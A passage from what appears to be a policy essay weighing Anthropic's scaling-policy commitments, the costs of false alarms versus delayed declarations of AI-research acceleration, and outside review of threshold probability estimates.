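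False alarms do cause harm. Filters get in the way of legitimate biologists, and a company that often raises false alarms may be ignored the next time. Anthropic's main concern is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. This is why Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. The argument is plausible against a long pause, but every company in a race can use it, and it is much weaker against measures that take little time.

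For AI research, an early declaration would have placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic. If it had announced in July that its models had plausibly crossed the threshold, its policy would have required an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would also have had to delay development until it either could make a strong case that the risk was contained or had lost its lead. Its planned security work and monitoring of AI development would have become more urgent. Most of these steps are useful even if the true acceleration was only 1.5. The harm from waiting is harder to bound, because if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, each month of waiting leaves less time to prepare.

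The calculation depends on p, and for months-long projects p comes from the same uncertain forecasts and expert estimates as the rest of the argument. A company under pressure to release a model can lower p without anyone noticing. Anthropic could limit this by stating in advance how likely a crossing must be before it acts, and by having an outside reviewer estimate that likelihood. It would still have an if-then commitment, triggered by the reviewer's estimate instead of a test score.
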